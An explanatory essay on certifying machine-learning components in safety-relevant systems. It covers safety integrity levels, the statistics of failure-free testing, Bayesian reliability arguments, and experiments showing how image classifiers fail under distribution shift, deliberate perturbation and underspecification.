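# Should Regulators Wait for AI Standards? Safety-Relevant Systems and the Limits of Testing

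## The question, and what safety standards do

A safety-relevant system is one whose failure can injure people or damage the environment, directly or through other systems. Examples include the flight controls of an airliner, the emergency shut-down system of a chemical plant and the software in a ventilator. In many industries, regulators want evidence that such a system is safe enough before anyone uses it, and for decades they have relied on published safety standards to determine what counts as evidence. The engineers who wrote most of those standards did not have machine learning in mind. In machine learning, the technique behind most present-day artificial intelligence (AI), a program acquires its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote, as older software does. Companies now propose machine-learning components for aircraft, nuclear plants, vehicles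 and medical devices, and regulators must decide about them before settled standards exist.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (September 2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) imagine a company that wants to put an AI system in a nuclear power plant's control room to help reactor operators decide what to do. At the time, no standard dealt specifically with such a system.

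A regulator that receives this request can answer in three ways. It can wait, refusing the adviser until a standard specifies what evidence is enough. It can restrict the adviser to work in which a wrong answer harms no one, such as searching old records for a training course, and accept that the plant gains less from it. Or it can admit the adviser to the control room now under other safeguards, such as existing standards where they fit and a simpler conventional system that catches dangerous errors. Restriction and admission can overlap. If the conventional system catches every dangerous error, the adviser's failures harm no one, which is the same result that restriction is meant to achieve.

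### Two meanings of waiting

People who want to wait for AI standards can mean opposite things. A safety engineer may mean that nobody should use an AI system until the standards are ready. A company facing a new AI law may mean that the legislature should postpone the law's duties, because without standards the company cannot tell how to comply. Meanwhile, it keeps using the AI. Delaying the use of AI protects people from its failures but also deprives them of its benefits, which may include greater safety. If only the legal duties are delayed, people get both the benefits and the failures, with fewer checks on either.

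Under European Union law, a harmonised standard is a European standard that, once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a manufacturer who follows it has met the legal requirements it covers. Without such a standard, the manufacturer loses a convenient way to prove compliance but must still comply, unless legislators also change the date the duty takes effect. Engineers can still work from standards that are not harmonised. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, lacked harmonised status, yet companies worldwide followed it and could use it to support a declaration that a product conformed with EU law.

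The effect of waiting for a standard depends on whether the law requires approval before a product can be sold or used. An airline cannot carry passengers in an uncertified aircraft, so an unfinished standard tends to keep AI out of aviation unless the applicant persuades the authority by some other route. Where companies can sell a product without prior approval, an unfinished standard does not keep AI off the market.

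### Hazards, failures and checks

A camera above a factory press will illustrate the terms that safety engineers use. Software examines each picture and stops the press when it detects a person within two metres.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here, the hazard is the press moving while somebody stands within reach, even if that person walks away unhurt. A failure mode is a particular way in which a component can fail. The camera system has two obvious failure modes, which are reporting a person who is not there and missing a person who is. A false alarm is non-hazardous because it only stops the press for a few minutes, though workers who tire of false alarms may switch the camera off. Missing a person is hazardous if the camera is the only protection. Suppose the designers add a pressure-sensitive mat that also cuts the power. The camera still misses people as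 often as before, but this failure mode is now non-hazardous because the rest of the system keeps a miss from causing harm.

Verification means checking that a component meets its written specification. If the specification requires the software to find any standing adult within two metres in normal factory lighting, the engineers check that it does. Validation means checking that the system and its specification do what is needed in real use. The camera could pass verification but fail validation because the specification omits a fitter kneeling behind the press, or because the two-metre distance assumes a stopping time that the press no longer achieves once its brakes wear. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by an American expert committee, describes verification as checking whether the engineers built the system correctly and validation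 as checking whether they built the right system.

Faulty specifications cause many control-system incidents. IEC (2022), an overview of the IEC's own standard, reproduces an analysis of 34 such incidents by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE attributed 44 per cent of them primarily to the specification, 15 per cent to design and implementation, and 20 per cent to changes made after the system entered service. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but errors in deciding what the system should do clearly outnumbered errors in building it.

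### How engineers show that conventional software is safe

IEC 61508 applies across industries, while ISO 26262 covers road vehicles and DO-178C covers airborne software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) matches the grades in these two standards to those of IEC 61508. The details differ, but the approval process has similar stages. IEC (2005) illustrates the process with a machine whose rotating blade sits behind a safety cover.

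Engineers start with hazard analysis. They list the states that could lead to harm, such as the blade turning while the cover is open, and derive a safety function from each. The safety function is what the system must do to prevent the harm, such as keeping the motor off whenever the cover is open. Risk assessment then determines how reliably the function must work. The engineers estimate how often the harm would occur without the function and how severe it would be, and compare the result with the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in that context. In an example from IEC, an unprotected machine would kill one person about every ten years, and a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would lengthen this to about 800 years. Engineers cannot decide alone whether 800 years is long enough; the National Academies committee thought that this needs a dialogue with companies,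 regulators and the public.

The specification records both results precisely enough to check. One of the IEC's samples requires a valve to open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, with a risk reduction of 150. Programmers then write the code and record which lines carry out each requirement and which tests check those lines. An assessor can use this record to trace the 2.6 bar requirement to the line that compares the sensor reading with that number, or to trace any line back to the requirement that explains it. A line with no requirement is a warning sign. For the higher grades of software, the tests must also exercise every branch that the program can take. People who did not build the system then assess the evidence, which the developers often present as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated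 use. If the system is changed later, the team returns to the stages that the change affects.

IEC 61508 has four grades of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Each sets a target range for dangerous failures, and SIL 4 is the strictest. The target's unit depends on how often the safety function is needed. An emergency shut-down needed at most once a year operates in low-demand mode, and its target is a probability of failing when needed. A function needed more often or continuously, like the press camera, has a target in dangerous failures per hour.

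| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure when called on | Equivalent risk reduction | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

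The valve, with its risk reduction of 150, therefore falls in SIL 2. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) converts between the low-demand and hourly columns by taking a year as roughly 10⁴ hours. A function that is called once a year and fails once in 10⁴ calls fails about once in 10⁴ years, or 10⁸ hours. That is a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper edge of the SIL 4 range.

Aviation's safety targets are among the strictest. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour for a whole aircraft and less than 10⁻⁹ for each key component. Aviation engineers use the 10⁻⁹ figure for catastrophic failures. It means one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. It is also the lowest rate that HSE lets anyone claim for a protective system in continuous operation. For road vehicles,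 the paper gives a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour.

This scheme still covers the AI adviser in the control room when a human makes the final decision. IEC includes decision-support tools in its standard if their wrong results affect safety. When a safety function depends on an operator's action, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety-related system. It typically assumes that the operator fails to act correctly one time in ten, even in a well-designed system, though exceptional care over design and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. On those figures, a human check reduces risk about as much as a SIL 1 function. The check may be less effective against bad advice, which doesn't signal that something is wrong as an alarm does.

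Nobody measures a software failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before the system goes into service. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often from experience with many identical parts. Software, which does not wear out, fails because someone made a mistake in the specification or the code, and it fails every time the triggering conditions recur. Safety engineers call such failures systematic, and according to IEC they are the reason SILs exist. For software, IEC 61508 therefore ties each SIL to a set of methods, with more rigorous specification, review, analysis and testing at higher levels. Engineers infer from good practice that these methods deliver the failure rate in the table. Regulators who approve conventional software accept this inference, largely because other people can inspect each step of the work.

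### How developers make a machine-learning component

The developers build the press camera's software by machine learning. They collect many thousands of factory pictures, and people draw a box around every person in them. These pictures and boxes are the training data. The component is a neural network, a very long formula that turns a picture into a guess about where people are. The formula has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are arbitrary at first, so the guesses are worthless. A training program compares the guesses with the boxes, combines the errors into a single score, called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this until the loss stops falling. The developers then try the network on held-out test data, pictures they kept out of training, because a network can do well on the pictures it was trained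 on and badly on new ones. They install the final weights in the factory, with an ordinary program that does the arithmetic.

An assessor can trace that ordinary program line by line but will learn almost nothing from it, because it only multiplies and adds, and it could be the same program if the network looked for tumours. The weights make it a detector of people, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement. Suppose the specification requires the camera to find people who are kneeling. The developers can test for this, but they cannot identify the weights responsible, because each weight affects the response to a great many pictures and nobody chose its value with kneeling people in mind. The National Academies committee judged it impossible to inspect the internals of a large model for errors and gaps in its coverage. The committee describes the training examples as the specification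 of a learned component. Nobody can photograph every possible scene, so that specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the network responding sensibly to scenes that fall between the examples.

Often it does not. Fragility is the tendency of a machine-learning component that performs well on its tests to fail on inputs that differ slightly or unexpectedly from them. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as strong evidence of a bear. The press camera could likewise learn to rely on orange vests if nearly everyone in its training pictures wore one. Held-out pictures from the same factories would show the same vests, so the tests would not reveal the fault, and it would first appear when a visitor came in wearing a dark coat.

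Ordinary error rates are also far from the figures in the table. The committee considers a 5 per cent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition programs. It contrasts this with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that conventional methods aim for in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because errors per picture and failures per hour are different quantities. A camera that takes twenty pictures a second and misses someone in one of them will probably detect him in the next, unless it missed him because of his coat, in which case it will miss him in all twenty.

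People who know the existing route well see poor prospects for fitting such a component into it. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list of system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reported that nobody he knew who was working on the next edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements, which call for more than 50 kinds of documentation. This is one engineer's account of his colleagues, though they do write the standard. He added that many of them were busy with a separate document on how to enclose such networks in other protection. In 2024, the three nuclear regulators, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, knew of no method for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure.

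Because tracing is not possible and mathematical proof is not feasible for large networks, the National Academies committee concluded that verification has to rely on testing. Tests must therefore provide nearly all the evidence for a claim about the press camera, such as one dangerous failure in ten million hours, whereas for conventional software they are one of several kinds of evidence.

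## How much testing a safety claim needs

If the press camera misses nobody in a year of testing, that is weak evidence that it fails dangerously only once in ten million hours. A camera that failed a thousand times as often, once in ten thousand hours, would still have a 42 per cent chance of getting through the year without a miss. Well before anyone proposed machine learning for safety work, engineers had worked out how long a test must run to rule out such a camera.

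### Failure-free hours

Assume that a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour and that its failures are independent, so each hour carries the same chance of failure whatever happened before. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−rt), which shrinks as the test gets longer. A tester who wants confidence C that the rate is below r must run the test until a system failing at rate r would have a probability of only 1 − C of passing. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

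t = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below r per hour, the system must run for about 3/r hours without failing, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. For 99 per cent confidence, it must run for about 4.6/r hours. If the system acts only on demand, the tester counts demands instead of hours, and r is the probability of failure per demand.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence for 95% | For 99% | Time needed for 95% |
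|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour (aviation's catastrophic failures) | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 342,000 years with one system |
| 10⁻⁷ failures per hour (the press camera) | 30 million hours | 46 million hours | 3,400 years with one camera |
| 10⁻⁴ failures per demand (the edge of SIL 4 in low demand) | 30,000 tests | 46,000 tests | three weeks at one test a minute |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (American drivers in 2013) | 275 million miles | 422 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |

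Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 per cent confidence means a system worse than the target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

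The road figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. The required distance is so great because deaths are rare. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one. For reported crashes it would take 1.6 million miles, which the 100 cars could cover in a month.

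These distances assume a perfect record. If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. A test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers if they are 20 per cent safer, and 215 billion if they are 5 per cent safer. Even a small improvement would save lives, but the smaller it is, the more driving it takes to demonstrate.

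### Fixing faults during the test

Developers normally test a program until it fails, correct the fault and test again, rather than run it for thousands of years and count the failures. As they repeat this, failures become rarer. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and predicts the failure rate of the latest version. If the curve could be trusted, a short test might support a strong claim.

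In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA estimated how long it would take to reach a safety target by testing and repair, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first stage of repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights for a controller that reads ten inputs a second. At 360,000 inputs per flight, that is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. According to a curve fitted to the program's failure probabilities, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The later faults rarely cause failures, and developers can't remove a fault until it appears. On the same curve, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the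 estimated wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

This calculation grants the model its main assumption, that faults go on getting rarer along the same curve far beyond the data.

Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target needs about 1.3 years of testing. A flight controller receives ten inputs a second, and the tester can't reduce that number. The tester also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

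### Building several versions

Another way to avoid the long test is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, any given pair fails together once in 10¹² runs. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs, or roughly 10⁻⁸ times per hour at one run a second. Testers could establish the one-in-a-million rate for each version in a feasible time and calculate the system's failure rate from it.

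Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can show this for very reliable software. Programmers working from the same specification may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

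Testers also can't simply measure how often versions fail together and use that figure instead. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so the joint failure rate can't exceed the system's failure rate. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would have to show that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes as long as testing the whole system. A shorter test can mislead them. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year's test would probably show no joint failures. Testers who concluded that the versions were independent would claim a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, when the actual rate is more than 300 times higher.

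Learned components could share failures in the same way. Two press cameras trained by separate teams may both rely on orange vests.

Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can reveal dependence between software versions but can't confirm independence at the failure rates aviation requires. They did not conclude that extra versions are useless, but engineers who use several versions to meet such targets are relying on judgement.

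### Starting from a prior opinion

The formula uses the test as the only evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian inference instead in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A Bayesian assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then revises these probabilities using the results.

An assessor with no initial opinion might treat every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, low rates become more probable, and the revised probability density for a rate r is t·e^(−rt). The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−rs) over that density, which is t / (t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

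Suppose a flight-control program has run for 10,000 hours without a failure. By the same expression, its chance of failing in the next hour is about one in 10,000, and its chance of surviving a billion hours is one in 100,000. An assessor who still claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour must have believed nearly the same thing before the test. Strigini said commercial aviation was in this position, in a December 2025 exchange on the system-safety engineers' mailing list quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). He said the limited running before certification added almost no support to whatever people had claimed beforehand, and that he and Littlewood thought the other evidence was too weak to make such claims plausible.

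Their objection also applies to conventional software, since regulators infer its failure rate from good development methods instead of measuring it. But an assessor can inspect far less of a learned component, and so has less reason to hold a strong opinion about its safety before testing.

### What the calculation assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a continuous safety function at SIL 3. The client brings an assessor logs showing that the system has run for 100 million hours without a relevant failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires only 30 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood would still reject the claim, because the client can't show that the formula's conditions hold.

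The tests must come from the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in use, with their frequencies. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the past and future profiles be identical, and they give an example in which nearly identical profiles are not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it does not perform its normal function. The maintainers left periods in this mode out of the operating history as irrelevant. If the new installation occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, however long the history is. Distribution shift, a difference between test data and data in use, is a familiar cause of failure in learned components.

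Something outside the recorded inputs can also affect how a program behaves. One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite-navigation signals in any way. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

The trials must also be independent. The press camera takes 1.7 million pictures a day, but if the same three people work at the press all day, those pictures amount to far fewer than 1.7 million independent tests. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that successive decisions by a vehicle's software are at best approximately independent.

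Testers must recognise every failure, which is hard when the system's own action changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that brakes a self-driving car when it judges the planned path to be dangerous. If the car stops safely, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Logs may also record that the monitor failed without recording whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake when it should have. An assessor using such logs can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious.

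Strigini conceded in the 2025 exchange that it is normally wrong to assume that neither the system nor the world it operates in will change. He still considered the calculation worth doing because it shows whether the evidence would be enough under the best possible conditions. If the evidence falls short under those conditions, it can't support the claim in real ones.

### Retraining the model

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Engineers who change a conventional program can repeat only the affected checks, but retraining a neural network can change every weight. If the developers of the press camera add pictures of kneeling workers and retrain it, the new version may find kneeling workers but miss people carrying ladders, whom the old version always found. The failure-free hours were recorded with the old version, and they count towards the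 new one only to the extent that someone can justify believing it is no worse.

Frequent updates therefore make long tests even longer. The 100-car fleet in Kalra and Paddock's example covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If its developer releases a new version every month and each release restarts the count, no version completes more than 1 per cent of the 275 million miles.

Many changes besides retraining can cause a safety claim to lapse without any obvious failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists fine-tuning, recalibrated sensors, new tasks and new users among them. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the system after major ones. A better average score is not enough to justify a release, because it can hide failures in cases that the previous version handled correctly, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026)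 points out for robots that revise their own learning. That paper proposes recording which checks the developers ran on which versions, and marking a check as out of date when anything it depends on changes. This prevents people from relying on expired evidence, but they still have to produce new evidence.

### Where testing is enough

Statistical testing works well for modest targets. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, noted in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of one in a million at 99 per cent confidence. His automated test bench ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, fast enough to finish all 4.61 million in about four hours. Some small programs accept so few inputs that a modest computer can try every one in a day. He also pointed out that in the 1990s analysts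 had estimated the reliability of the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

Ashmore's rapid testing depends on a test oracle, an automatic way to tell whether each answer is right. His was a formal specification that a computer could run alongside the program. The press camera has no such oracle, because a person has to look at each picture and mark who is in it. Marking thirty thousand pictures is feasible, and perhaps a few million, provided they represent the factory fairly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that testing learned components against an operational profile was still at an early stage, and they knew of only two recent studies that did it. Their own method also accounts for how a classifier responds to small changes to each input. For software that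 runs continuously, testing is measured in hours, and Ashmore thought millions of hours was barely plausible.

Testing alone can therefore support a claim about a learned component that acts rarely, has a target no stricter than about 10⁻⁴ per demand, and faces situations testers can reproduce. The press camera runs continuously and has a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so it falls well outside these limits.

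### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Developers always have some grounds for confidence before the first road test, and ignoring them overstates how much testing is needed. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include these grounds, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend all of those probabilities, and when failures are rare, arbitrary details in them can determine the answer.

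Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90 per cent confidence that a car is at least a hundred times safer than the required level. Many different lists of probabilities fit that statement. The method searches all of them and reports the result from the least favourable one. When the test has produced no failures, this list puts the good cars exactly at the developers' goal, ε, and the bad ones just above the required rate, p, where a test has most trouble exposing them. If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence after n failure-free miles is

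C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If p is Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a goal a hundred times lower, an assessor who starts at 90 per cent confidence reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles instead of 275 million. One who starts at 50 per cent needs 273 million, almost no reduction. One who starts at 95 per cent needs no miles, so the whole claim rests on evidence from before the test.

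A single death changes these figures drastically. The least favourable list now gives the good cars a death rate close to zero, so the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. If the best rate current vehicles could achieve is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, which Zhao and colleagues use as an example, the assessor who began at 90 per cent needs about 1.6 billion miles.

The argument then depends on where the initial confidence comes from. For a simple protection program in a nuclear plant, an assessor may give some weight to the possibility that it contains no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Zhao and colleagues look instead to safety subsystems that contain no learned parts, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers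 can verify these subsystems by established methods, so they may provide the strongest prior evidence for a car that relies on AI.

The same method can give partial credit for old evidence after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of keeping or discarding all of it. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free traffic scenarios in summer, the assessor is 84.4 per cent confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in a thousand. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds very little, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is in fact no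 more dangerous.

In this example the software stays the same and only the season changes. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues had applied the approach to new software versions, but there too the assessor must give a reason to think the new version is no worse. That is difficult for a retrained network because its developers can't say exactly what changed.

### More cars and simulated miles

Jones (2025) called the estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles silly because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would take 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in about five months. His arithmetic is right, and it removes much of the difficulty for products sold in large numbers. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to releasing them, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show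 before release. The fleet would also have to run the same software for those five months, in the places and weather of the developer's intended market.

A developer can sometimes collect hours in parallel without putting anyone at risk. Ten thousand factories could install the press camera alongside the pressure mat, still rely on the mat to stop the press, and record each time the camera missed a person the mat had detected. Running day and night, they would accumulate the 30 million hours in about four months, but would need 34 years for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

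Developers can test over far greater distances in simulation than on roads. By 2020, Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total is 36 times what Kalra and Paddock's failure-free test requires, but it supports the same claim only if dangerous situations occur as often in simulation as in real traffic and the car's sensors respond to them in the same way. Engineers can also make rare events more frequent in the simulator and correct the results for this afterwards, but Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated models. To validate a simulator for the rarest situations, engineers have to compare it with real examples, and a test fleet of ordinary size meets very few.

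## Experiments on how machine-learning systems fail outside their tests

A mismatch between test conditions and real ones can change a failure rate enormously. Suppose a detector misses a person once in 100,000 clear-weather pictures and once in 100 snow pictures. Its developers test it on a collection in which 0.1 per cent of the pictures show snow, so they should expect a failure rate of

0.999 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

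which is about 2 in 100,000. The detector then goes through a winter in which 20 per cent of its pictures show snow, and the rate becomes

0.8 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.2 × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻³

or about 2 in 1,000. The software is the same, but it fails a hundred times as often.

The calculations follow the definition of failure probability in Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). Like other software, a network that has stopped learning fails on the same inputs every time. Its probability of failure is the combined probability of those inputs, so it depends on how often they occur. Pai applies this to a camera that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. A missed warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots also look for the signs, yet the camera is allowed to miss signs on only 2 in 10,000 flights. If the detector in the snow example made one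 decision per flight, it would meet that limit in its test, but its failure rate in winter would be ten times the limit.

The developers could easily overlook the problem. In a test of 100,000 pictures, 100 show snow. The developers should expect one miss among those and one among the rest, and two misses in 100,000 looks excellent. If they sorted the results by weather and became suspicious, they could collect 10,000 snow pictures, find about 100 misses, and work out the failure rate for any winter. But they would first have to think of checking for snow, and likewise for orange vests, kneeling fitters and whatever else affects the network.

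### New pictures and damaged pictures

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing classifiers on new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a similar collection of photographs. Although the new sets closely followed the original collection procedures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

The classifiers ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new test pictures as on the old ones, and each point gained on the old test went with more than a point on the new one. This was evidence against the suspicion that developers had gradually fitted their classifiers to the old pictures, which should have made improvements shrink or vanish on the new test. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. The old test was therefore useful for comparing classifiers, but it was a poor guide to how often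 any of them would be wrong.

Other experimenters change the pictures on purpose. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test pictures with added blur, pixelation, simulated snow and similar damage. ObjectNet shows some of the same kinds of object in more varied settings and positions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained many copies of two kinds of network and tested them on both sets. ResNet-50 is a standard classifier, and BiT is a scaled-up one that was first trained on a separate collection of pictures. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the most severe level of damage.

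| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT, the bigger network, is much less fragile than ResNet-50. Blur removed about two-fifths of BiT's accuracy and most of ResNet-50's. But a user who knew only BiT's ordinary score of 86 per cent would still greatly overestimate its accuracy on images from a shaking camera.

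Classifiers have improved on ordinary tests. In its 2025 report, the National Academies committee puts the best error rate on ImageNet below 3 per cent, down from 26 per cent before deep learning. But the committee also describes continuing problems in medicine. Models trained on images from one type of MRI scanner lose accuracy on other machines, and systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease do poorly on data from other hospitals. Control systems have the same weakness. A drone whose controller had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but after the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily.

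### Small deliberate changes

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a measure of its error. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and shift each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Changes too small for a person to see can have a large combined effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. For tiny changes, the network's output responds roughly in proportion to each one. If n numbers each change by ε and each has an influence of about w, changes that all push the same way move the output by nεw. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by √n·εw. With 150,000 numbers, the deliberate changes therefore move the output nearly 400 times as far. A network can pass every test with random noise and still fail on a picture that looks no different.

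The change can also be made to physical objects. The National Academies committee describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers put carefully designed stickers on stop signs, and a model of the kind used in self-driving cars classified the signs as speed-limit signs. Security researchers have also made a model give wrong diagnoses by altering medical scans in ways that radiologists could not see.

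A system's failure rate depends heavily on whether anyone wants it to fail. A pattern designed to fool the system almost never arises by chance, so without an attacker it adds practically nothing to the failure rate. But an attacker can present it every time, and the assessor can't estimate from past inputs how often that will happen. Some of the changes that fool medical models need no attacker. The committee's examples include rotating the image, which could happen if a technician positions the patient slightly askew.

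### Networks with the same score

The figures in brackets in the table come from a separate finding. A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. D'Amour and colleagues trained their 50 copies of ResNet-50 with the same program and pictures, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of the copies' scores was about 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 2.4 points on pixelated pictures, more than twenty times as large. The scores of the larger BiT networks varied about twenty times as much on pictures with changed contrast as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on damaged pictures.

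The copies also made different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 25 per cent of ordinary pictures of the objects that ObjectNet covers, and on 51 per cent of the pictures in ObjectNet. For BiT, the figures were 9 and 25 per cent.

Many different sets of weights fit the training pictures and pass the test equally well, just as a set of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. The training program arbitrarily returns one of these sets, though they may behave differently on anything the test doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

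The team found the same thing in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten copies, again with different seeds, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on this camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely because there were only 287 pictures from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated that chance would produce a difference this large less than 1 per cent of the time. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities differed markedly on the fifth.

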